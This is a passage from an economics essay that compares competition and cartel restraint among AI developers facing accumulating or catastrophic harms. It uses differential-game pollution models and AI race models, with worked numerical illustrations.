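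Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives an idea of how long a delay might last. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through the takeoff, a period of very rapid AI progress, in 18 months. If they all followed a common rule on how much of their resources goes into research, it would take 69 months. That is a little over four more years. Defences that improve by 20% a year would cut the yearly harm by 57% in that time, and defences that improve by 2% a year would cut it by 8%. (The danger in Gan's model is a catastrophe that all the labs share, so only the length of the delay carries over to a stock of harm.)

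In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, delay has value because safety keeps advancing even when firms slow down. Two firms each choose a speed between zero and one at every moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds and never fades. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant rate between zero and one. When firms run at full speed, their capability grows faster than the threshold. If the threshold rises at a quarter of that speed, each year at full speed opens a gap that takes a three-year pause to close.

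That result depends on the threshold rising while the firms pause, and people who work on AI disagree about whether it would. Patching software, vaccinating people and screening orders for synthetic DNA can all continue without a better model, but defences built on AI may need one. In the extreme case where defences improve only as fast as AI does, a pause leaves the gap unchanged.

The effect of slowing down also depends on who does it. The leading developers reach a dangerous capability before others do, which gives defenders time to study it and prepare. If only the leaders slow down, the followers still reach the capability on the same date, but defenders have less warning. Leaders who slow their research create this problem, but they can avoid it by finishing the model, withholding it from release, and sharing it early with the people who maintain critical software.

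### Damage that rises faster than the stock

So far we have assumed that each unit of stock does the same damage, but damage may rise faster than the stock. A bank can cope with a few more fraudsters but may have to close a service if there are too many, and a hospital can recover more easily from one cyberattack than from three at once. A common way to write the total damage per year is γS²/2, where S is the stock. The last unit added then does γS of damage a year.

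If γ is 0.0125, damage in the competitive steady state is 0.4 a year, the same as before. Damage in the cartel's steady state falls from 0.25 to 0.156, because the units the cartel avoids are the most harmful. With the rest of the illustration unchanged, the cartel now does better than competition on both measures.

| Illustration: damage γS²/2, γ = 0.0125 | Competition | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Steady-state welfare | 0.08 | 0.219 |
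| Discounted welfare per period, starting from no stock | 0.267 | 0.292 |
| Discounted welfare per period, starting from a stock of 8 | 0.08 | 0.145 |

The gain now depends on when the cartel forms. It is 0.025 a year if the cartel forms before any harm has accumulated, and 0.065 if it forms after the competitive stock has built up. The same calculation also completes the condition in Lambertini and Mantovani. With four firms and damage only from the stock, a cartel gives higher steady-state welfare when γ is greater than about 0.54δ². More damage (a higher γ) or slower decay (a lower δ) therefore favors the cartel.

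Benchekroun and Long show that when damage rises in this way, the best output falls as the stock grows. In the illustration, it falls from 0.78 to 0.55. Competing firms produce 0.8, which is almost exactly right in the early years but far too much later on. The cartel's output of 0.5 is close to the best level in the long run, but it restrains sales heavily early on, when there is little harm to avoid. An agreement written for safety could start loose and tighten as the stock grew, whereas a cartel that only wants profit has no reason to change its output.

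A government that can tax the firms could follow this path. Benchekroun and Long find that the best policy sometimes begins with a subsidy, even though unregulated firms would produce too much at every date. The subsidy shrinks as pollution accumulates and eventually becomes a tax, so the firms limit their output to make the subsidy last longer.

According to Benchekroun and Ray Chaudhuri, in *Environmental policy and stable collusion*, a tax that depends on the stock of pollution can make a cartel stable, which a uniform tax does not. Welfare can then be lower than if the government had left the firms alone, a danger Buchanan warned of in a different setting.

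### Thresholds

Harm can also increase suddenly as it accumulates. In some lakes, phosphorus from farms builds up for years with little visible effect. Past a certain level, the lake can suddenly lose much of what makes it useful, and the mud on the bottom releases the phosphorus it has collected back into the water. *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw, 2026) uses this kind of lake as its test case. AI would reach a comparable point if people who already had dangerous tools used them to make better ones, because the stock of dangerous tools would then grow even if developers sold nothing more.

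Return to the first illustration, where damage was proportional to the stock and the cartel lost narrowly on discounted welfare. Add a threshold above which outsiders suffer an extra loss every year. The competitive stock heads for 8 and the cartel's for 5, so the position of the threshold matters a lot:

- Above 8, neither stock ever reaches it, and the threshold is no argument for restraint.
- At 6, competitors cross it after about 14 years and a cartel never does. An extra loss of just 0.01 a year, about 2% of what users and developers gain under competition, is enough to make the cartel better.
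- At 4, both cross it, competitors after 7 years and the cartel after 16. The cartel buys nine years, and the extra loss has to be about 0.02 a year to tip the balance.

In practice nobody knows where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, competitors have an 80% chance of eventually crossing it and a cartel has a 50% chance. The expected loss then rises in proportion to the stock as it grows from zero, just as if *h* were higher. The same theory therefore still applies, and an unknown threshold of this kind can strengthen the case for restraint, depending on how large the loss would be.

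If harm falls again once the stock drops back below the threshold, developers can correct a mistake by restraining output later. If the feedback sustains itself, as the mud can in a lake, restraint that begins after the threshold is crossed may come too late, however strict it is. The monograph *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a similar dividing line between containment and runaway for AI agents in finance. The outcome depends on how fast defenders can prevent disasters compared with how fast growing capability creates new openings for disaster. Better detection and the ability to reverse transactions do not help with danger that is both systemic and irreversible. Restraint could help there by slowing the appearance of new openings, but where defenders are already well ahead it would mostly bring drawbacks.

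Cai and colleagues also find that parties who don't cooperate can sometimes come close to the cooperative outcome if each adjusts its behaviour to the state of the lake. The people around the lake suffer when it turns bad, so they have their own reason to slow down as the danger grows. Developers that bear none of the harm have no such reason, so a threshold would not make them careful. Four competitors would go on selling 0.8 units a year up to the threshold and beyond it, and a cartel would go on selling its 0.5.

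## What if developers bear part of the harm themselves?

So far we have assumed that outsiders bear all the harm, which gives neither competing developers nor a cartel any reason to count it. In practice, developers bear some of it. A court may order a developer to compensate the people its system injured. If one company's product fails badly, customers may stop trusting AI in general, and careful developers lose sales too. Governments may react to an accident with rules for the whole industry, as Germany did when it ordered all its nuclear reactors to close after the 2011 Fukushima meltdown in Japan. A large enough catastrophe would end every developer's profits.

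A court order affects the company that caused the injury, if the victims can prove which company that was, while lost trust, new rules and catastrophes affect the whole industry, whoever was at fault. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act deliberately spreads the cost of nuclear accidents in a similar way. If an accident costs more than the damaged reactor's insurance covers, the operators of other large reactors must contribute, up to a limit.

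A developer that bears some of the harm has a reason to sell less. A cartel often chooses a worse level of output for society than competitors do, even though its members cannot shift the harm onto one another.

### Market power on top of caution

Let θ be the share of the harm that the industry bears, and suppose that its N members split this share equally. One more unit of output does marginal harm *m*. A lone developer counts only its own part, θ*m*/N, while a cartel counts θ*m*. If damage is proportional to the stock, total output is

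(N − θ*m*)/(N + 1) under competition and (1 − θ*m*)/2 under a cartel.

The best output for society is still 1 − *m*. If θ is 1, the cartel bears all the harm, but it also holds back sales to raise the price. It therefore sells half the best amount, whatever *m* is. Buchanan's warning applies again because bearing the harm changes the cartel's output just as a tax of θ*m* would.

| Illustration, N = 4 | Output, competition | Welfare, competition | Output, cartel | Welfare, cartel |
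|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0.5, developers bear none | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| *m* = 0.5, they bear all, split equally | 0.7 | 0.105 | 0.25 | 0.094 |
| *m* = 0.5, each pays for its own harm | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.094 |
| *m* = 0.8, developers bear none | 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.5 | −0.025 |
| *m* = 0.8, they bear all, split equally | 0.64 | −0.077 | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| *m* = 0.8, each pays for its own harm | 0.16 | 0.019 | 0.1 | 0.015 |

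(Welfare here counts each unit of harm once, whoever bears it.)

When *m* is 0.5 and the developers bear none of the harm, the cartel produces the best amount for society. If they bear all of it, the cartel halves its output and welfare drops to 0.094. Competitors' output falls from 0.8 to 0.7, closer to the best amount, and welfare is now higher under competition than under the cartel. At *m* = 0.8, welfare is again higher under the cartel. Competitors who share the harm still sell 0.64 when the best amount is 0.2, because rivals bear three-quarters of the harm from each developer's sales.

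For any θ, the cartel does better than competition if

*m* > *d*₀/(1 − θ*d*₀),

where *d*₀ is the break-even harm when developers bear nothing, 0.35 for four of them. The threshold rises to 0.42 if they bear half the harm and to 0.54 if they bear all of it.

Making developers bear more of the harm therefore improves output over a wider range of *m* under competition than under a cartel. Four competitors sell too much whenever *m* is above 0.25, even if θ is 1, so a larger share always brings their output closer to the best level. A cartel sells too much only when *m* is above 0.5, and even then too large a share would make it sell too little. The best share for a cartel is 2 − 1/*m*, which is a third at *m* = 0.6 and three-quarters at *m* = 0.8. A government that knew *m* well enough to set this share could just as well set the output directly.

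The case for a cartel weakens further if each developer pays for exactly the harm that its own sales cause, because competitors then can't shift that harm onto others. Four competing developers sell 80% of the amount that is best for society, while a cartel sells 50%, so competition does better at any level of harm, as long as society wants some output. If courts could trace every injury to the developer that caused it and make that developer pay in full, developers would have no good argument for restraining output together.

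A cartel has a stronger incentive to do safety work that lowers the harm from everybody's output, such as developing a better method for detecting misuse. When developers split the harm equally, a lone developer receives a quarter of the benefit from such work, while a cartel receives all of it. At *m* = 0.5 with θ = 1, the cartel would serve society better than competition if it lowered the harm per unit by about 6%, leaving aside the cost of the safety work. But competitors can also pay for such work together without agreeing on how much to sell.

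### When rivals react to the stock

When damage is proportional to the stock, developers have no reason to change their output as the stock grows. If damage rises faster than the stock, a developer that bears part of the damage will sell less when the stock is larger, and its rivals can foresee this.

In an open-loop equilibrium of such a game, each developer sets its output for every future date at the start and sticks to the plan. In a Markov-perfect equilibrium, each adjusts its output to the current stock. If a developer sells one more unit and its rivals have fixed plans, the extra harm stays in the stock until it fades. If its rivals sell less when the stock is larger, they offset part of the extra harm by giving up their own sales, so the developer has less reason to hold back. Since every developer has this incentive, together they produce more than they would under fixed plans.

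Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (1992), in *International aspects of pollution control*, studied this problem for governments whose countries share a stock of pollution. Pollution is highest if the market ignores the damage, lowest if a single planner decides for all countries, and in between if governments act separately. If separate governments cannot commit in advance, they charge polluters less and clean up less, and pollution is higher.

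The ability to react to each other can hurt everyone involved. *A Crash Course in Differential Games and Applications* (De Zeeuw, 2024) describes a two-stage example that Starr and Ho devised in 1969. Two players each try to keep their own costs low. If both commit at the outset to a move for each stage, their total costs are 3 and 2. If they choose the second move after seeing where the first has led, each tries to exploit the other's expected response, and each player's total cost is 4.

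How much this matters in practice is less clear. An earlier calculation for acid rain found that the long-run stock of pollution was about ten times larger when countries reacted to it. *Dynamic Pollution Games* (Mason, 1997) contradicted that result and showed that the gap depends heavily on how pollution travels between countries. *Prices of Anarchy, Information, and Cooperation in Differential Games* (Başar and Zhu, 2011) found that, in a class of simple games with very many players, the total cost when players react is between 0.71 and 1.41 times the cost under fixed plans, so reacting can lower the total.

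Reacting to the stock does little harm in the earlier illustration where damage rises with the square of the stock. Suppose the four developers bear all of that damage in equal parts. Their total output settles at 0.686 a year if they follow fixed plans, and at 0.696 if each follows a rule that is a straight line in the stock. The best long-run output is about 0.55. Nearly all of the excess arises because each developer bears only a quarter of the damage, and very little because each expects its rivals to cut back. One more unit of stock leads a developer's three rivals to cut their combined output by about 0.007 a year, while 0.1 of that unit fades by itself, so the rivals' response is like a slightly faster rate of decay. Their cuts also raise the price, which gives the developer a second reason to sell more now.

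Who bears the damage makes a much larger difference. The competitors below follow the straight-line rule whenever they bear the harm.

| Illustration: N = 4, damage γS²/2, γ = 0.0125 | Bear none: competition | Bear none: cartel | Bear all: competition | Bear all: cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output in the steady state | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Steady-state welfare | 0.08 | 0.219 | 0.151 | 0.213 |
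| Discounted welfare per period, starting from no stock | 0.267 | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.259 |
| Discounted welfare per period, starting from a stock of 8 | 0.08 | 0.145 | 0.121 | 0.115 |

Discounted welfare is higher under the cartel when developers bear none of the damage, but higher under competition when they bear all of it, even if a large stock has already built up. Steady-state welfare, which leaves out the early years, is higher under the cartel in both cases.

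### Restraint without an agreement

In *International Pollution Control*, Dockner and Van Long (1991 working paper, published in a journal in 1993) asked what two countries could achieve with rules more complicated than straight lines. Each country benefits from its own emissions and suffers from the shared stock of pollution. With straight-line rules, each emits less when the stock is higher, and the long-run stock exceeds the level the two would choose together. If one country cuts its emissions sharply, the stock falls and the other responds by emitting more.

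The countries can do much better with curved rules. Dockner and Van Long found a family of these rules, each supporting a different long-run stock. As the discount rate approaches zero, the lowest of these stocks approaches the cooperative level, even without an agreement or threats. The lowest stock that the curved rules can support is the one the countries would choose under full cooperation if their discount rate were twice as high. Two countries that discount at 5% could therefore lower the stock to about the level that fully cooperating countries would choose at 10%.

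Dockner and Van Long warned against concluding that governments could leave pollution alone. They assumed identical countries with complete information and no uncertainty, and the countries benefit only if both choose matching rules from infinitely many possible ones. Cai and colleagues add that, as Wirl established in 2007, the result holds only if the benefits of emitting have a particular shape (the elasticity of marginal utility must be increasing).

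The mathematics also had a gap. The curved rules don't cover every level of the stock, so if one country pushed the stock outside their range, nothing would determine what the other would do. That makes it hard to say that following the rule is a country's best choice. Jaakkola and Wagener (2026), in *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*, closed the gap by allowing rules with sudden jumps. Using Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model, they found all the equilibria in which the players follow the same rule with a limited number of jumps.

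The straight-line equilibrium is the worst of them, apart from some in which coordination fails badly. In a rough calibration to climate change, with five equal powers and a discount rate of 1.5%, it achieves a little over half of the gain from full cooperation, measured against ignoring the damage. The best equilibria achieve 80% to 100% of that gain, depending on how much carbon is already in the air.

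These better outcomes depend on a kind of threat. In the best equilibrium from the current stock, the countries spend 13 years emitting more than they would under the straight-line rule. Then, when the stock reaches a critical level, they all abruptly cut emissions to the amount that keeps it there. If any country pushed the stock higher, all of them would start to emit more and the climate would drift towards a much worse state. Each country keeps its emissions low for fear of this. Jaakkola and Wagener also describe traps in which every country emits heavily because the others do, and no country could stop the stock from rising even if it stopped emitting.

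If AI developers could follow such rules, they might not need a cartel or any enforcement, but they would probably still have to talk to each other first. De Frutos and Martín-Herrán observe that most of this literature assumes, openly or not, that the players negotiate beforehand over which rules to follow. Competitors who agreed on how each would respond to a growing danger would be agreeing on output, even if nobody had to enforce the agreement.

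The threat also suits developers poorly. It works only if a larger stock hurts them, so it fails when θ is zero. Carrying it out would hurt outsiders too. Developers might not carry it out anyway, since Jaakkola and Wagener concede that in some situations the players would abandon the rules if they could renegotiate. Countries can measure the carbon dioxide in the air, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the capacity to misuse AI.

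Developers also have a different aim from the governments in these models. The governments care about what their own consumers gain from production, so their joint choice is good for those consumers. Developers care about profit, so together they would choose the cartel's output. Coming close to that output without an agreement would harm users almost as much as a cartel would.

### Which AI harms come back

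A developer is most likely to bear part of a harm that happens soon, injures someone identifiable and has an obvious source. If a company's customer-service chatbot gives refunds it shouldn't, the company can complain or switch to another developer within the week. The break-in at Hugging Face was also this kind of harm, because the victim was a well-known company and OpenAI could identify the models involved.

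It is harder to make developers bear harm that accumulates. Someone who runs a fraud in 2030 may use a leaked model, a method learned from a second developer's chatbot and software written with a third. The victim has no practical way to divide the blame among the three developers. A developer that has released its weights openly often cannot see who is using them. So the lasting harms, which provide the main argument for joint restraint, are among those that developers are least likely to bear. In the model's terms, θ is probably small where *m* is large.

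Delay lowers the share further. A developer that expects to pay later will discount the payment at its own rate, which may be higher than society's. In the first illustration of accumulating harm, the marginal harm was 0.333 at a discount rate of 5%. A company that demands a 15% return would count only 0.2, or 60% of the harm, even if it were certain to pay for everything. If the harm never faded, the company would count only a third of it.

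Developers' share of the largest harms is also limited because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If all the developers together were worth $5 trillion and AI helped someone start an epidemic that cost the world $50 trillion, bankrupting them all would still leave other people with 90% of the cost. (Both figures are invented.) Models in which a catastrophe ends all the firms' profits include a real incentive to be careful, which may be strong if managers also fear for their own lives. But the lost profits are only the firms' share of the harm, and the rest of the world would lose far more.

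Harms also differ in how much attention they attract. One spectacular accident could prompt a ban, while a steady rise in small frauds might prompt no response, even if the frauds did more harm in total. Developers that jointly restrained output to avoid a crackdown would concentrate on harms that might make the news. Such restraint could be valuable, but it would not necessarily address the greatest dangers.

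A cartel could also reduce the share of the harm it bears instead of reducing the harm itself. If a law capping liability would save four developers the same amount each, one that lobbied alone would pay for the whole campaign and get a quarter of the benefit, while a cartel of all four would get all of it. So although cooperation leads developers to take more of the harm into account, it also gives them a stronger reason to lobby for such a cap, or to keep quiet about incidents that might lead to new rules.

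Even without lobbying, a cartel's output is an unreliable guide to how dangerous AI is. When the marginal harm rises by 0.1, the best output falls by 0.1. A cartel that bears all the harm cuts its output by 0.05, one that bears a fifth cuts it by 0.01, and one that bears none doesn't change it. Four competitors that split all the harm equally cut their total output by only 0.02, so a cartel responds more strongly to a shared danger. But an outsider who saw a cartel reduce its sales would have trouble telling whether it had learned of a new danger or found a more profitable price.

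## Do models of the AI race find that competition makes outcomes worse?

Most models of the AI race find that competition makes outcomes worse, but the firms in them rarely compete over sales. Developers in the textbook model choose how much to sell, whereas those in AI race models usually choose how fast or how carefully to build, or when to release. The harm in race models is usually a single catastrophe that hits everyone at once.

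An early model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams try to be the first to build advanced AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, describes it as a model in which only one team succeeds and the risk of disaster depends only on that team's safety choice. How hard the teams race also depends on "enmity", meaning how much each minds a rival's victory. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same idea. At an enmity of zero, a team values a rival's safe success as much as its own, so it has no reason to skimp on precautions, while at an enmity of one, it considers that success as bad as a disaster.

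### Racing for a prize of negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. If the same resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

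When there are enough firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. An invented example shows how this can happen. Two firms can each race or stay out. Winning is worth 100, and each firm loses 100 if doom occurs, whether or not it raced. If both race, the chance of doom is 40%. If only one races, it can take more care, and the chance is 25%.

When both firms race, each expects 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10. A firm that drops out while its rival keeps racing expects −25, so it stays in. If neither raced, both would be better off, at zero, but either could then expect 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 100 = 50 by racing alone.

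Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the point at which the expected value turns negative the critical market size. Giving every firm more resources, such as computing power, always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because they have room to invest in both speed and safety. Limiting everyone's computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry.

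The model also offers one explanation for why executives who warn about AI keep building it, and why they may ask for rules that bind everyone. A firm can want a slower race without being willing to slow down alone. It may ask for a common rule for the sake of its profits rather than the public.

A firm's own caution has little value if it doesn't lower the total risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the extreme case, in which a catastrophe harms every player equally, whoever causes it. A player deciding whether to deploy now or let a rival go first faces the same harm from a catastrophe either way, so that harm doesn't affect its choice. In this model, fear of a catastrophe doesn't slow the race, however severe the catastrophe would be.

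### How far rivals go before they stop

Fear of a shared disaster can restrain competitors if each sees what the other does and responds. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that improve their technology at the same constant speed, and each decides when to stop for good. Better technology earns a firm more, partly at its rival's expense. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits rises with the leader's technology alone and disappears once both firms have stopped.

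Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes beyond a specific level of technology. At that level, the percentage increase in profit from moving slightly ahead of a rival that has just stopped is no larger than the added risk of losing everything. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will have no reason to continue. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that competing firms go at least as far as a monopolist would.

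Suppose that a year of development makes a firm's customers 2% more valuable. Between evenly matched rivals, it also wins enough of the other's customers to add another 4%. The yearly risk of disaster starts at zero and rises by one percentage point with each year of development. With a standard formula for how the firms divide the customers, the two bounds are 5.2 and 6 years, and the chance of disaster along the way is between 13% and 16%. (These numbers are an illustration. The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had never developed anything.)

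If the two firms maximised joint profit, they would ignore the 4%, because one firm's gain in customers is the other's loss. They would stop after two years, with a 2% chance of disaster. Competition makes the outcome much riskier here even though both firms are rational, fully informed and afraid of the disaster.

The result is worse if firms are slow to learn of each other's decisions, because a firm that stops may lose ground for a long time before its rival responds. If detection is very slow, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Quick detection rules out these equilibria but tempts each firm to wait for its rival to stop first.

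Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival might never stop, whatever the danger. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible. Faster detection can at first make things worse here, because a firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

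### How much of the race is about the prize?

Gan quantifies the difference between racing and coordination in a scenario with three labs. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. The takeoff runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If any lab causes a catastrophe, all three lose everything they would have earned. Otherwise, one wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it.

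The scenario comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, labs that use half their computing power for capability research complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that competing labs choose to use exactly half. At that setting, a lab with a one-year lead has 2.5 times its rival's odds of winning.

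Delay helps in this model because safety knowledge grows with time. A year of safety research at the normal rate removes nearly two-thirds of the danger at every later level of capability. If researchers learned nothing about safety, slower development would only expose the world to dangerous systems for longer, and even cooperating labs would not slow down.

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the hazard, added up over the whole takeoff, by at least

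N*r* + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of industry value. With three labs, *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the sum is about 8.3%. Labs that choose one research share for all of them need a reduction of only *r*, or 0.25%.

Two effects explain the difference between these figures. Each lab takes into account only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Each lab can also improve its odds of winning the prize by pulling ahead of the others, but the odds stay the same if all the labs speed up together.

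| Gan's scenario, three labs | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If the prize stopped depending on speed, the chance would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of that reduction. But if each lab first had to count all the hazard it adds, the chance would fall to 33%, and then removing the contest would provide only 39% of the reduction. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it adds gives three times as much relative weight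 to every gain from speed, including better odds of winning the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

These shares fall if AI is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the whole gap is only 21 points. The contest closes 69% of that gap if it goes first, 20% if it goes second, and 44% on average.

I would not put much weight on the exact shares. The contest's share is large partly because Gan chose the contest's strength to produce the assumed speed. Gan also mentions surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't ask about a full-speed takeoff, but if the chance at full speed were below about 12%, no contest of any strength would fit the assumed race, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would push labs to spend more than half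 their computing power on research.

The common rule would also nearly halt capability research, leaving it 0.06% of computing power. Labs would still get through the takeoff because their computing power doubles every six months. If nobody would tolerate a delay of more than a year, the best common rule would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe, down from 75%.

Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. If a single lab adopts the rule's research share, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down when a firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, however, a little restraint makes rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with what the labs would earn anyway.

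An agreement to spend more on safety would not replace one on speed either. If all three labs in the model raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they would also raise capability research to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if they followed a common rule on research as well. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects that it will not slow the race.

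Labs would also slow to the coordinated pace if they all immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable, because none could then get ahead. Gan notes that real releases come with a lag and that foreign rivals would read them too. A bigger problem is that the danger in this model comes from the labs' own systems, so it does not matter who else learns the techniques. If the danger is instead that people misuse what they learn, publishing everything could be among the worst policies.

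### Does a third rival make things worse?

Polborn agrees that a second developer makes a dangerous technology more dangerous, but finds that adding more developers after that reduces the danger. In the model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but if any developer loosens them past some unknown point, everyone suffers a catastrophe, so the risk depends only on the least restricted technology.

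In a simple version, where risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

1 / (1 + N²(1 + *w*/N) / ((N − 1)α*w*)).

*w* is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how much a stronger technology improves the odds of winning. In the table, *w* is 0.1.

| Chance of catastrophe | 1 developer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
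| Polborn, α = 3 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| Polborn, α = 30 | 0% | 42% | 39% | 35% |
| Gan | 6% | 53% | 75% | 81% |

With more rivals, a slightly stronger technology is less likely to win, so a developer gains less by taking an extra risk. Its own loss if a catastrophe kills it hardly changes with the number of rivals who die too. In Gan's main calculation, by contrast, each lab bears a smaller share of the industry's hazard as the number of labs grows, so it takes less account of the danger it creates. Gan also considers a version where every lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. Each lab may then slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs.

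Polborn's result holds as long as the gain from winning is no larger than the loss from a catastrophe. This is plausible if the catastrophe is human extinction. It is less plausible if the worst that can happen to a company is bankruptcy, since market leadership might be worth far more than the company is today.

The two models also differ in what creates the danger. In Polborn's, every lab's technology becomes unsafe at the same hidden point, so a fourth lab adds risk only if it goes further than the rest. In Gan's, each lab can have its own accident, so every additional lab adds risk. AI developers probably face both kinds of danger, so it is hard to say whether merging four of them into two would help. The merger would lower the risk from 81% to 53% in Gan's model but raise it from 35% to 42% in Polborn's riskier case. Neither result counts against an agreement that includes every developer,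 because both models find the lowest risk when there is only one.

Polborn also finds that the developers all end up with the same restrictions, and that the one most eager to win determines how loose those restrictions can be. The worst outcome, in which nobody has any restrictions, is always an equilibrium, because once one rival is completely reckless, a careful developer gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

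### Releasing too early, or waiting too long

Competition can also lead to bad decisions about when to release a system. Choi and colleagues model two firms, each with a new AI system that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its system now, or test it privately and decide later. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe on release, and the firm pays for part of the damage. The system is then known to be unsafe, and the firm withdraws it. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half of the market after its rival releases one too.

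This example assumes that private tests are perfect and that the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 55% chance that they are unsafe. Serving the whole market with a safe system earns 1 per period, a catastrophe costs the industry 1, and a firm with a head start keeps 80% of the market. With these invented numbers, the model's formulas give the following expected profits.

| Profit of firm A, profit of firm B | B waits | B releases now |
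|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0.225, 0.225 | 0.09, 0.26 |
| A releases now | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.175, 0.175 |

If both firms wait, they learn from the tests whether the system is safe and avoid the losses from a catastrophe. A firm that releases alone loses 0.10 on average in the first period (0.45 − 0.55), but it expects to gain 0.36 in the second from its larger share of the market. Each firm therefore does better by releasing now, whatever the other does, so both release and end up with less than if they had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

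With a smaller head start of 70%, each firm would do what it expected its rival to do, whether that was to wait or release. At 60%, both would wait. The race is also more likely when the two systems share flaws, because a firm is then more likely to face a safe competitor later, which makes a head start worth more.

Whether society also prefers waiting depends on two things the firms ignore: the benefit to users and the damage the firms do not pay for. Suppose that a safe system gives users a benefit of 1 per period and that a catastrophe does total damage of 2, of which the industry pays 1. Total benefits and damage are then both twice what the firms count, so society ranks the choices as the firms jointly would. Waiting is worth 0.9 to society and releasing now is worth 0.7. Competing firms release now anyway, so an agreement to wait would make society better off.

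If users instead gain 3 per period, releasing now is worth 2.5 to society and waiting is worth only 1.8. An agreement to wait would still raise the firms' profits, but it would make society worse off, even though the firms could truthfully say that it prevented a catastrophe.

Competitors can also wait too long. Suppose that the chance of an unsafe system is 60%, private tests catch three-quarters of unsafe systems, and a head start is worth 60% of the market. If both firms release now, each earns 0.10. But a firm that lets its rival go first earns 0.16, because it learns whether the technology is safe while the rival takes the risk. If both wait, each earns about 0.07, which is more than the 0.04 either would earn by releasing alone. So competitors both wait, while a cartel would release sooner because both firms earn more by releasing together.

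That possibility deserves less weight when the harm lasts. In this model, the industry learns something valuable from early release because a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does more damage, but a company can't withdraw a system after releasing its weights.

### When unsafe AI costs its seller money

Competition can increase spending on safety if customers or regulators punish a business for its mistakes. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots, that rent an AI model from a single provider. A chatbot that gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking can damage an agency's reputation, so safety training lowers the agency's costs. Tsoy finds that competing businesses generally spend more on such training than would maximise the industry's profit.

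The textbook Cournot model with two identical firms shows why. If one firm spends money on safety that lowers its cost per unit by 0.01, its profit before that spending rises by about 0.0045, while its rival's profit falls by 0.0022. If the two agreed on how much to spend on safety, they would count only the net gain of about 0.0023 and would spend less. Users gain another 0.0022 from the lower price, so society gains about 0.0045, the same as the firm that spent the money. In this example, a firm deciding alone therefore has the right incentive to spend on safety, and an agreement would halve that incentive.

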